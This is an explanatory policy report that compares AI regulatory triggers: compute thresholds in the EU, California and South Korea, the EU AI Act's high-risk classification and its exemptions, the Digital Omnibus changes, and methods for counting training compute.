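# High-Risk Categories, Systemic-Risk Thresholds and Compute Triggers in AI Regulation

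## What a regulatory trigger is and what it would mean to share one

In AI regulation, a trigger is a condition that brings stricter duties into force once a product or company meets it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act has several. A program that screens job applicants carries extra duties because of how it is used. A general-purpose AI model, the Act's term for a model that can do a wide range of tasks and go into many products, carries extra duties if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. California's 2025 law, SB 53, sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and keeps its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and, as Eichen explains in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, combines California's threshold with two further conditions. A developer that sells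 in all three places has to run three separate tests on the same model.

### Models, systems and unequal duties

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, define an AI model as a neural network's architecture, or layout, together with its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in inputs and returns outputs. Under Recital 97 of the EU Act (in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*), a model likewise needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. In early 2023, for example, GPT-3.5 was a model and ChatGPT was a system that OpenAI had built on it. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system because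 it has an interface.

The model and the system often have different makers, so the boundary between them can determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of the app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components of the app had elicited the behaviour. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023, when it banned the system, ChatGPT, over personal data that had gone into the model, GPT-3.5. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may well have stayed in the model, since disclosures could not remove it.

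Statutes do little to clarify the difference between an AI model and an AI system. Sun and colleagues collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms, and many of the latter define a model only by its relation to a system. The text of SB 53 on the legal database Counsel Stack defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs, which is nearly how the EU Act defines an AI *system*. Two laws can therefore differ in what their thresholds measure, whatever numbers they set.

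The usual reason for giving companies different duties is proportionality, the principle that the burden on a company should match the risk it creates. Holding a student's small model to the same requirements as the most capable models would be expensive and protect nobody. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) points to older laws that work this way. US labour law exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and US banking law puts banks with $250 billion or more in assets under closer supervision. The EU Act has similar tiers for models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models must, with some exceptions for open-source releases, keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that pose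 systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm across the Union from the most capable models, must also evaluate those models, mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

### What a trigger can look at

A regulatory trigger can be based on the use, the model or the developer, a distinction Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) draw in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Use-based triggers apply to what people do with AI, such as hiring or lending, and much of the burden falls on the businesses that deploy it. Model-based triggers depend on some property of the model, most often the amount of computing used to train it, and shift the burden to the company that trained it. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer the third kind, which depends on the company as a whole, for example on its yearly spending on AI research.

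Each of the three triggers can be met without the others. A small free model that ranks job applicants meets only a use trigger. A huge model that its maker is still testing in-house can meet a model trigger with no users. A company that spends billions a year on AI research would meet a spending trigger before it had finished training anything. Legislatures also mix the triggers. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the EU Act regulates systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

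Different aims also call for different triggers, so one that suits a law about bioweapons may not suit a law about mortgages. Arnold and Bernardo (2025) observe in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that a policy against algorithmic discrimination concerns a meaningfully different set of systems and actors from other AI policies.

### FLOP, compute and a sense of scale

The most common model trigger is training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. One floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. Training compute is a count rather than a speed, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, likens it to the distance a car has travelled. People often confuse the two. Eichen describes a legal threshold of 10^26 as operations *per second*, as do Ball and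 Ramakrishnan, but that would measure a machine's speed, not the compute used to train a model.

A developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would perform 10^23 FLOP in just under three hours, 10^25 in about twelve days and 10^26 in nearly four months.

The European Commission associates 10^23 FLOP with training a model of one billion parameters on a large dataset. It treats that figure as an indication that a model is general-purpose, with exceptions above and below it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* places GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of 2023, above 10^25, and puts 10^26 at roughly five times GPT-4's training compute. The first model past 10^26 was xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025, according to Maldonado in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. In November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration,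 put the leading models at around 10^27, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but across hundreds of millions of users the total can exceed training compute many times over. Some models also perform better when they use more inference compute on a question, and a measure of training compute does not reflect that improvement.

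Training compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the rule cares about. The paper *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. Definitions that layer proxies this way are especially prone to drift from their purpose.

### Choosing what to measure

The California Report, by Bommasani and colleagues, gives the fullest general account of how to pick a trigger. Governor Gavin Newsom requested it in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill on advanced models. The report defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. It sorts the candidate quantities into four families and identifies a precedent for each in ordinary regulation.

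| Family | Example for AI | Precedent in other law |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer workers escape some injury record-keeping |
| Cost | Training compute, or its price | Factories need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year |
| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
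| Impact | Number of commercial users | The EU scrutinises platforms with 45 million monthly users more closely |

Triggers in the cost and model families both concern the model itself, while impact triggers are the closest to its use. As a starting point, a legislature should choose a quantity that matches its aim. If it wants to shelter start-ups, it should count staff or revenue, and if it fears misuse of a particular ability, it should test for that ability.

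One practical constraint is timing. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but it learns test results only once the model exists and the model's impact only after release. A law cannot sensibly require a company to take care over training data if the company finds out a year later that the law applied to it. People also have to agree on how to take the measurement, and outsiders have to be able to check it. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, warn that letting companies alone decide whether a rule covers them may lead to widespread "null compliance".

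They therefore rate training compute as practical but a poor guide to risk, and would use it, if at all, as a simple first filter. They rate generic company measures lower still. A headcount test could miss small firms with very influential models (they name the Chinese company DeepSeek) and include giant firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Tests of risk and measures of impact match the aims of safety policy best, but it is unclear which tests are trustworthy, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know who uses it. Whichever metric is chosen, they want the law to allow changes to the metric itself as well as to the threshold.

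According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 is meant to implement the report's recommendations, but it follows them only loosely. The statute combines compute, which the report advises against using alone, with revenue, a generic company-level measure of the kind the report cautions against. The combination excludes very large firms that do only a little AI work, since they never train a model above 10^26 operations, but it also misses small firms with dangerous models below that threshold.

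### The two errors

Any threshold can go wrong by catching harmless models or by missing dangerous ones. Maldonado calls the first error a "compliance tax", because developers pay for audits and reports on models that threaten nobody. This error also spreads a regulator's few experts more thinly. The second error leaves a dangerous model outside the rules written for it.

Take ten invented models, and suppose that someone knows for certain which are dangerous.

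| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous? | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10^23 | No | No | No |
| B | 8 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No |
| C | 4 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| D | 9 × 10^24 | No | No | No |
| E | 2 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| F | 5 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| G | 8 × 10^25 | No | Yes | No |
| H | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| I | 3 × 10^26 | No | Yes | Yes |
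| J | 6 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A threshold of 10^26 covers two of the four dangerous models, H and J, but misses B and F. It also covers one harmless model, I. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 adds F, along with two more harmless models, E and G, but still misses B. B might be a specialised biology model, a type that can be risky at very little compute, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover five of the six harmless models. No threshold classifies all ten models correctly, because the harmless model I used more compute than the dangerous model F.

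A second condition can help by broadening a trigger if joined with "or", or narrowing it if joined with "and". *Legal Considerations* describes both in successive versions of SB 1047. The May 2024 version covered models above 10^26 *or* any that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so that it wouldn't miss strong models trained with less compute. The final version covered models above 10^26 *and* costing over $100 million to train, so that it wouldn't cover too many as computing got cheaper. In the invented example, "above 10^26, or able to help a novice make a pathogen" would cover B if B had that ability. A condition added with "and" might exclude I, though a badly chosen one would exclude H too.

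Real regulators do not have the "Dangerous?" column. People who disagree about where the line should go often disagree about what that column would contain and which error is worse. Sacks objected that a proposed 10^25 line in the United States would impose costs on smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. His objection concerns the first error and does not address how many models like F there are.

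### Four degrees of sharing

When people propose that jurisdictions share a threshold, they can mean four different things, each more demanding than the one before.

The least demanding way to share a trigger is to share its metric. The EU and California both count training compute, so a developer can keep one kind of record for both. They can still classify the same model differently. For example, the EU presumes that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the model is too small to meet California's definition of a frontier model.

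Laws can also share a number. Maldonado reports that New York (since amendments in March 2026) and Illinois match California's definition, as does a bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives. South Korea also uses 10^26, but its law further requires that the system be state of the art and that it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP when the leaders are at 10^27. In California it has a frontier model, and the heavier duties apply if its revenue exceeds $500 million. In Korea the model may well fall outside the safety rules, since a model that far behind the leaders is hard to call state of the art.

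Two laws with the same compute threshold can cover different models if they count compute differently. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* found no agreed standard for counting training compute, and most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large dataset. California's SB 53 adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material that a model produces. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 1 × 10^25 for synthetic data. Counting only pre-training gives 8 × 10^25, while a literal reading of California's list, which does not mention synthetic data, gives 9.5 × 10^25. The EU's method gives 1.05 × 10^26, the only total above a 10^26 threshold.

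Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this problem even among US states with near-identical statutes, where a model could be covered in one state but not another. Korea's guidelines allow several methods, which Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* lists as theoretical estimation, statistical estimation and hardware logs. Two honest developers could presumably report different totals for the same work.

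The most demanding degree of sharing is recognition, where one regulator accepts another's classification as its own. Counting compute the same way would not produce recognition by itself, because regulators keep some discretion. In the EU, a provider whose model passes 10^25 floating-point operations may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Commission may agree. Another government could decide otherwise about the same model and the same total. Recognition would spare the developer from arguing its case again, but the second government would have to accept a judgment it did not make.

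Korea has taken a step in this direction by letting businesses reuse documents from a fundamental rights assessment under the EU Act for Korea's own impact assessment. The ministry in charge is also working out procedures for recognizing specific foreign frameworks. But Korean law still determines whether a system counts as high-impact, and Eichen warns companies not to assume that a high-risk label from the EU or Colorado will carry over.

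## How laws define high-risk uses

Legislatures define high-risk uses differently. The EU's test is the most elaborate, and drafters elsewhere have borrowed parts of it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system can be high-risk if it is a safety-relevant part of a regulated product, such as a lift, or if its maker intends it for one of a list of sensitive uses, such as marking exams.

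The high-risk label requires a system's provider to manage risks, check training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible, but it does not ban the system. The Act uses "provider" to mean whoever develops a system and sells it under their own name.

Classification starts from the system's intended purpose, which is the use described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. If a company advertises an assistant for every kind of office work and doesn't consistently rule out hiring, the European Commission will treat hiring as one of the assistant's intended purposes. A line in the terms of service excluding hiring is not enough if the rest of the company's material promotes that use. If the provider does consistently exclude hiring and an employer sets the assistant up to screen applicants anyway, the employer takes on the provider's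 duties.

### The product-safety route

An AI system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. That product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an outside body before sale. The Annex I laws cover toys, lifts, radio equipment, pressure equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other products.

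A component can count as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission gives the example of a camera system that stops an industrial robot when a person walks into its cell, which qualifies by its purpose. Software that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency has no safety purpose, but it qualifies if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. Software that only schedules the heating does not qualify, because the worst outcome of a failure is a cold house or a larger bill. Providers have less control over the failure test than the purpose test, because it depends on how the product is built rather than how they describe it.

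Some product laws let a manufacturer skip third-party assessment if it follows harmonised standards, the official technical specifications that give a presumption of compliance. Under the Commission's draft reading, such a product still "requires" third-party assessment for the purposes of the AI Act. A toy maker that uses the standards option would therefore still have a high-risk system if the toy's AI is a safety component. The law firm Osborne Clarke calls this a broad interpretation that covers more products than businesses may have assumed, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

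### The listed uses

Article 6(2) makes a system high-risk if its intended use is on the list in Annex III, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces in full. The list has 25 specific uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A system in one of these areas is not covered unless its specific use is listed. For example, the list includes software that decides who gets into a school, but not software that plans the school's bus routes.

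Similar uses within an area can be classified differently. The list covers credit scoring of individuals but not fraud detection, and pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance. A system that identifies a face in a crowd by searching a database is high-risk, but one that compares a traveller's face with their passport photo is not. The European Commission would also exclude a system that assesses a company owner's creditworthiness to support a company loan, because it considers the company the main beneficiary.

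At this stage, the list covers any system whose intended use appears on it, even if a person makes every final decision.

### The exemption and the profiling rule

Article 6(3) lets some listed systems out. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6*, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing decisions. That sounds like an invitation to assess the risk of each system. In practice a provider has to meet at least one of four conditions, and the European Commission rules out any separate assessment of risk beyond them. Its draft has examples on both sides of each condition:

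| Condition | Meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed document | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones, for staff to review | Deriving criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
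| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions a benefits officer needs | Recommending an outcome in the officer's case |

Like any trigger, this design can cover too much or too little. A harmless system that meets none of the conditions is still classified as high-risk, while a system that meets one is exempt even though, as the Commission concedes, "certain risks might remain".

No system that profiles people can use the exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but drawing conclusions about them from those groupings is. The rule also protects people other than the obvious subjects. For example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in recruiters' decisions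 would normally meet the third condition, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and cannot use the exemption.

Providers can use the exemption without permission. They write down their reasoning before the system goes on sale, including why it does no profiling, and enter the system in a public EU database. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce product rules, can request the document, overrule the provider, and fine a provider that misclassified its system to escape the rules.

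### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company sells employers a program that reads applicants' CVs, compares them with the job description and gives the recruiter a ranked list of the five best matches. The recruiter then decides whom to interview.

1. The program infers from the CVs how to produce a ranking, so it is an AI system under the Act.
2. The company sells it for choosing among applicants, so that is its intended purpose.
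3. It is neither a regulated product nor a safety component of one, so the product route does not apply.
4. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment, and it specifically names analysing and filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The program is on the list, and the recruiter's final say does not take it off.
5. It meets none of the four conditions for exemption. Ranking involves a value judgment, so it is more than a procedural task. No human ranking exists for it to improve, and it is not reviewing past decisions. It is not preparatory either, because it evaluates the very people the recruiter has to choose between.
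6. It uses personal data to predict how well each applicant would suit the job, which is profiling. That would block the exemption even if step 5 had gone the other way.

The program is high-risk. The European Commission's first example of a high-risk recruitment system is nearly identical, and the Commission classifies it as high-risk because recruiters would rely on its scores as a primary input.

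Without the ranking, the program still reads every CV, but it only copies degrees, employers and dates into a database that recruiters can search. The answers to steps 1 to 4 stay the same. The answer to step 5 changes because organising information is a limited task with no material effect on who is chosen. At step 6, recording a degree without judging it is not profiling. The program is therefore exempt, but the company still has to document its reasoning and register the program.

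The program remains high-risk even if a recruiter must approve every ranking. It also remains high-risk if the provider splits it into one module that reads CVs and another that scores them, because authorities will assess the two together. Changing who uses the program can change its status. If the company sells it to jobseekers to rank vacancies for their own use, it falls outside the recruitment entry, and the provider has nothing to register under that entry. But if an employment agency uses a similar program to suggest vacancies to jobseekers, the Commission considers it high-risk, even though the calculation may be the same.

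The draft guidance is weakest on borderline cases. It exempts a searchable database of CVs but classifies as high-risk a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and returns matching profiles. A recruiter who types "five years' experience" into the exempt database would presumably also get a list of matching profiles. The Commission does not explain how much a search function may do before it becomes a sourcing tool. It also calls the database a "narrow procedural task" but mistakenly cites the paragraph on preparatory tasks. The exemption holds under either condition, but the error suggests that the categories are hard to distinguish, even for the people who drafted the guidance.

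*Employment Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, tells employers that the exemption offers "limited relief" and that a system is probably high-risk if it materially influences a decision about someone's career.

### Amending the list

Article 7 lets the Commission change Annex III by delegated act, without a new law. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects within three months. To add a use, the Commission must show that the use falls in one of the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. In the text that Eduverse reproduces, the criteria include how widely people use the system, how much harm it has already caused, whether those affected can opt out, and how reversible the outcome is. Adding a ninth area would take ordinary legislation.

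The Commission can remove a use only if it finds that the use no longer poses significant risks and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission *may* also add or modify conditions for the exemption if it has concrete and reliable evidence that some listed systems pose no significant risk, but it *must* delete a condition if such evidence shows that the deletion is necessary to maintain protection.

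The Commission must review the list every year. By 27 July 2026, two years after the Act became law, the list had not changed, perhaps because the rules for listed uses do not yet apply.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amends the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its biggest effect on high-risk systems is to delay the rules that apply to them. According to the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for the product route from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament counts two missed deadlines and only one published standard by October 2026.

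The high-risk rules apply to systems that went on sale before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. If the invented ranking program goes on sale in November 2027 and its maker never significantly redesigns it, it can remain exempt from the high-risk duties indefinitely. Systems meant for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

Most of the other changes concern the overlap with product law, where manufacturers faced two sets of rules for the same machine. The Future of Life Institute text narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or non-safety quality control no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act's general definition also covers danger to property, but this exception doesn't mention it, so on a literal reading a convenience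 feature whose failure could damage property but not hurt anyone may no longer qualify. A product that needs outside assessment only because of radio interference, or some other risk unrelated to health and safety, no longer meets the second condition.

The amendments also require the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, which AI Act duties may be limited because a product law already gives equal or better protection. They moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly and must be introduced through the product law. An AI system that stops a robot when someone enters its work cell can therefore still be classified as high-risk, but its maker will find the requirements for it in machinery law.

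The exemption kept its four conditions and its rule on profiling, but the public can now see less about exempt systems. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed to stop registering these systems. The legislators kept registration, but the form no longer includes the provider's summary of why it considers the system exempt or the list of countries where the system is on sale. A rejected applicant who looks up the CV database can see which condition the provider relied on, but not why the provider thinks it applies.

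The Omnibus also moved supervision of some of these systems from national authorities to the Commission's AI Office. The AI Office now supervises a hiring tool, for example, if the company that built it also built the general-purpose model it runs on.

### The state of the guidelines

The Act gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines on classification. The Commission held a first consultation in June and July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, but did not publish a draft until 19 May 2026. It then extended the second consultation by a month, to 23 July, according to Secure Privacy (2026). The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

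Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But it will probably shape how national authorities read Article 6, and companies have little other guidance. The May draft is already out of date in places because the final text of the Omnibus came two months later. For example, the draft still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for treating a system as already on sale, but the Omnibus ties that cut-off to the new dates.

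### South Korea, Colorado and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act calls its equivalent category "high-impact" AI. A system qualifies if it operates in one of the areas listed in the Act and could significantly affect, or endanger, human life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The listed areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan assessment and public services. Korea makes impact part of the definition, whereas the EU lists a use first and then exempts some systems. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the science ministry to confirm. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the law's first year.

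Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, treats an AI system as high-risk if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether, or on what terms, a consumer gets education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The law excludes systems that perform narrow procedural tasks or detect patterns in past decisions. The wording of these exclusions is close to the EU's, but Colorado has no general rule that profiling cancels them.

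In August 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the law's effective date from February to 30 June 2026 to give itself another session to rewrite it. The 2024 text is therefore best read as an example of how to define the category, not as a statement of current Colorado law.

Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill, PL 2338/2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. The Senate's version has a list of high-risk uses much like the EU's, but differs in two ways. Several entries carry their own risk condition. Self-driving vehicles, for instance, count only where they could seriously endanger people's physical safety. The bill would also let regulators add uses to the list by applying general criteria. The Chamber was free to rewrite any of these provisions.

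The table compares the four lists. "Not named" means that a use has no entry of its own, though a broader entry might still cover it.

| Use | EU | South Korea | Colorado (2024 law) | Brazil (Senate text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public benefits and services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Education | Admission, grading, exam monitoring | Student assessment up to secondary school | Enrolment and opportunities | Admission, assessment, monitoring |
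| Lending | Credit scores of individuals | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as an essential private service |
| Insurance | Life and health only | Not named | Yes | Perhaps, as an essential private service |
| Housing | Not named | Not named | Yes | Not named |
| Health care | Triage and eligibility; devices through product law | Yes | Yes | Help with diagnosis and procedures |
| Energy and water | Safety components | Yes | No | Safety components |
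| Vehicles | Through product law | Transport systems | No | Self-driving vehicles |
| Policing | Five uses | Biometric data in investigations | No | Yes |
| Borders and migration | Yes | Not named | No | Yes |
| Courts | Yes | Not named | Legal services only | Yes |
| Influencing elections | Yes | Not named | No | Not named |

All four lists include hiring, education and public services, and all but Brazil's clearly include lending. In these areas, an institution holds most of the power and a person has a lot to lose. A common definition could start with these uses and meet little opposition. The lists differ because the laws have different purposes. Colorado was writing a consumer protection law against discrimination, so it covered housing and left out power stations. The EU and Brazil also wanted to restrain police forces and border agencies.

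The ranking program would very likely count as high-risk or high-impact under all four texts, since every list includes hiring and the program's output strongly affects who gets an interview. A program that ranks prospective tenants for private landlords clearly meets Colorado's definition, but it would be high-risk in the EU only if it also did something on the EU's list, such as producing a credit score.

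### How well the EU test sorts real systems

The best-known attempt to apply the EU test to real products dates from March 2023 and is now mainly of historical interest. The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, tried to classify 106 AI systems from ordinary business functions under the drafts of the Act. It classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, but could not classify the other 40%, so the true high-risk share of the sample could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases were mostly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety.

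The 40% figure is not a reliable estimate of confusion today, because the 106 systems were not a random sample of the market and the drafts lacked the final version of the exemption. The study does show that experts may be unable to classify a large share of ordinary products even when a list looks precise. An earlier appliedAI survey also suggested this. A third of the European AI start-ups that answered expected their systems to be high-risk, whereas the Commission had assumed 5% to 15% of AI systems would be. The start-ups may have been too cautious in classifying their own systems, but the Act also relies on self-classification.

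The May 2026 draft partly fixes the problem that appliedAI found. For recruitment alone, the European Commission gives 20 labelled examples: nine high-risk, six off the list and five exempt. A company whose product resembles one of them can now tell which group it falls into. Other companies have to interpret terms of degree for which the draft sets no measure. An evaluation tool is in scope if it "appreciably influences" a decision, an advertising tool is in scope if it "meaningfully conditions" access to jobs, and a decision about a worker's terms must reach a "threshold of significance".

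New York City's Local Law 144 provides evidence of what companies do when they classify themselves. It requires employers to publish bias audits of certain automated hiring tools, but only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and in practice the employer decides whether it does. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 paper *Null Compliance* and found published audits from 18. Some of the others may have used no such tool, some may have decided in good faith that theirs was out of scope, and some may have broken the law. Outsiders could not tell which, the problem of "null compliance" that the California Report warned about. The EU does better because a provider that claims the exemption has to register, but a provider that decides its product is not on the list registers nothing, like the employers in New York.

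### Fixed lists or case-by-case assessment

The main argument for a fixed list is that companies need to know their duties before they sell anything. They can check a product against a list while they can still change its design, and the list is supposed to give the same answer in all 27 member states. Critics can reply that the list provides less certainty than it appears to, since appliedAI could not classify two in five systems and the Commission's draft chapter on Annex III runs to nearly 150 pages. That is a fair criticism of this list, but a general test of "significant risk" would need at least as much explanation, with no listed entries to base it on.

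Supporters of case-by-case assessment also point out that harm depends on circumstances a list does not account for. Annex III treats a ranking tool that helps a bakery choose between four applicants the same as one that rejects 100,000 people a year for a large employer. A list also misses whatever legislators did not think of or could not agree on, and the tenant-ranking program shows that one missing word can leave a use off the list. Defenders of the list can answer that the Commission can add uses. Housing might fit into the existing area of essential private services. But the Commission would have to show that the risk matches that of the uses already listed, and harm can continue for years while it collects the evidence.

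A more basic problem with case-by-case assessment is deciding who should do it. Regulators would need far more staff to examine every product, and companies would have to wait for them. Companies that assess their own products have an obvious interest in finding them harmless. The people affected are badly placed to object, since a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her. If the law lists hiring tools as high-risk, the provider has to justify taking its tool out of the category, rather than someone else having to justify putting it in.

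For these reasons, a list with a narrow exemption seems better for deciding which systems count as high-risk in uses such as hiring, where victims can't easily see the harm. Much of the case-by-case judgment can come later, when deciding how much testing or documentation each system needs. The bakery's tool and the large employer's can both be high-risk without needing the same amount of work. South Korea's system, in which a ministry confirms a product's status, is also worth copying for borderline products if the ministry answers quickly and publishes its reasoning.

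But the exemption works only as well as outsiders can scrutinize it, and the Omnibus made this harder. Providers have to write the full assessment anyway, so a summary of their grounds would have added only a few sentences. With those summaries in the database, journalists and rival companies could have spotted bad arguments. Now national authorities must find them by requesting documents one at a time.

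## How training compute is counted

Compute thresholds sort models by the amount of computation used to train them, whereas high-risk lists sort AI systems by their intended use. Developers have to work out the amount themselves because regulators cannot read it directly from the chips. The two standard methods are to calculate it from the model's design and training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method, or any other, provided that the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The guidelines do not bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

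### Estimating from the model's design

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each training token, the computer makes a forward pass through the model to produce a prediction, then a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. The forward pass takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass takes roughly twice as much work, so the total is about six operations per parameter per token:

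C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute, C, is about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Repeated text counts each time it is used in training. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained for 164 passes over 61 billion tokens, which makes D about 10 trillion.

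The formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with the others in the context, the stretch of text the model handles at once. The Commission says the formula suits models whose parameters greatly outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in the context. This looks like a slip, because a model with a billion parameters would pass that test even with a context of a billion tokens. One twelfth of the context length should instead be compared with the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside it. At a width of 16,384, the omitted work adds about 4% to the count for a context of 8,192 tokens, but about 67% for one of 131,072. The error is usually small because developers tend to do most of their training on shorter contexts.

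### Estimating from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and their utilisation (U), the share of that peak they achieved:

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 60 days at 40% utilisation, and each chip has a peak of 10^15 operations a second. Sixty days is 5.184 million seconds, so the total is about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

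If both calculations describe the same training run, the hardware figure is about 15% higher. One likely reason is that chips do work the design formula doesn't count. When a machine crashes, the developer goes back to the last saved copy of the model and repeats the lost steps. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again when needed. The Commission lets them leave this recalculation out of the total, but a hardware estimate will include it unless U covers only useful work.

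Utilisation is also easy to misread. Monitoring software often shows the share of time a chip is busy, which can be far higher than the share of its peak speed that the chip reaches. If the developer in the example entered 90% instead of 40%, it would report 9.3 × 10^25.

A 15% difference is well within the Commission's tolerance and does not matter for a model this far above 10^25. An error within the tolerance can matter a great deal near the threshold, where a developer that honestly estimates 8.0 × 10^24 could have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission tells developers whose estimates fall below the threshold to keep monitoring their totals but does not ask them to add a safety margin.

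### What belongs in the total

The EU threshold applies to cumulative compute, and the Commission's general rule is to include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) names only compute from the original training run and later changes to the model. The bill's wording is that the total "shall include" these, which may allow other compute to be counted.

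| Item | Commission guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | Included, unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
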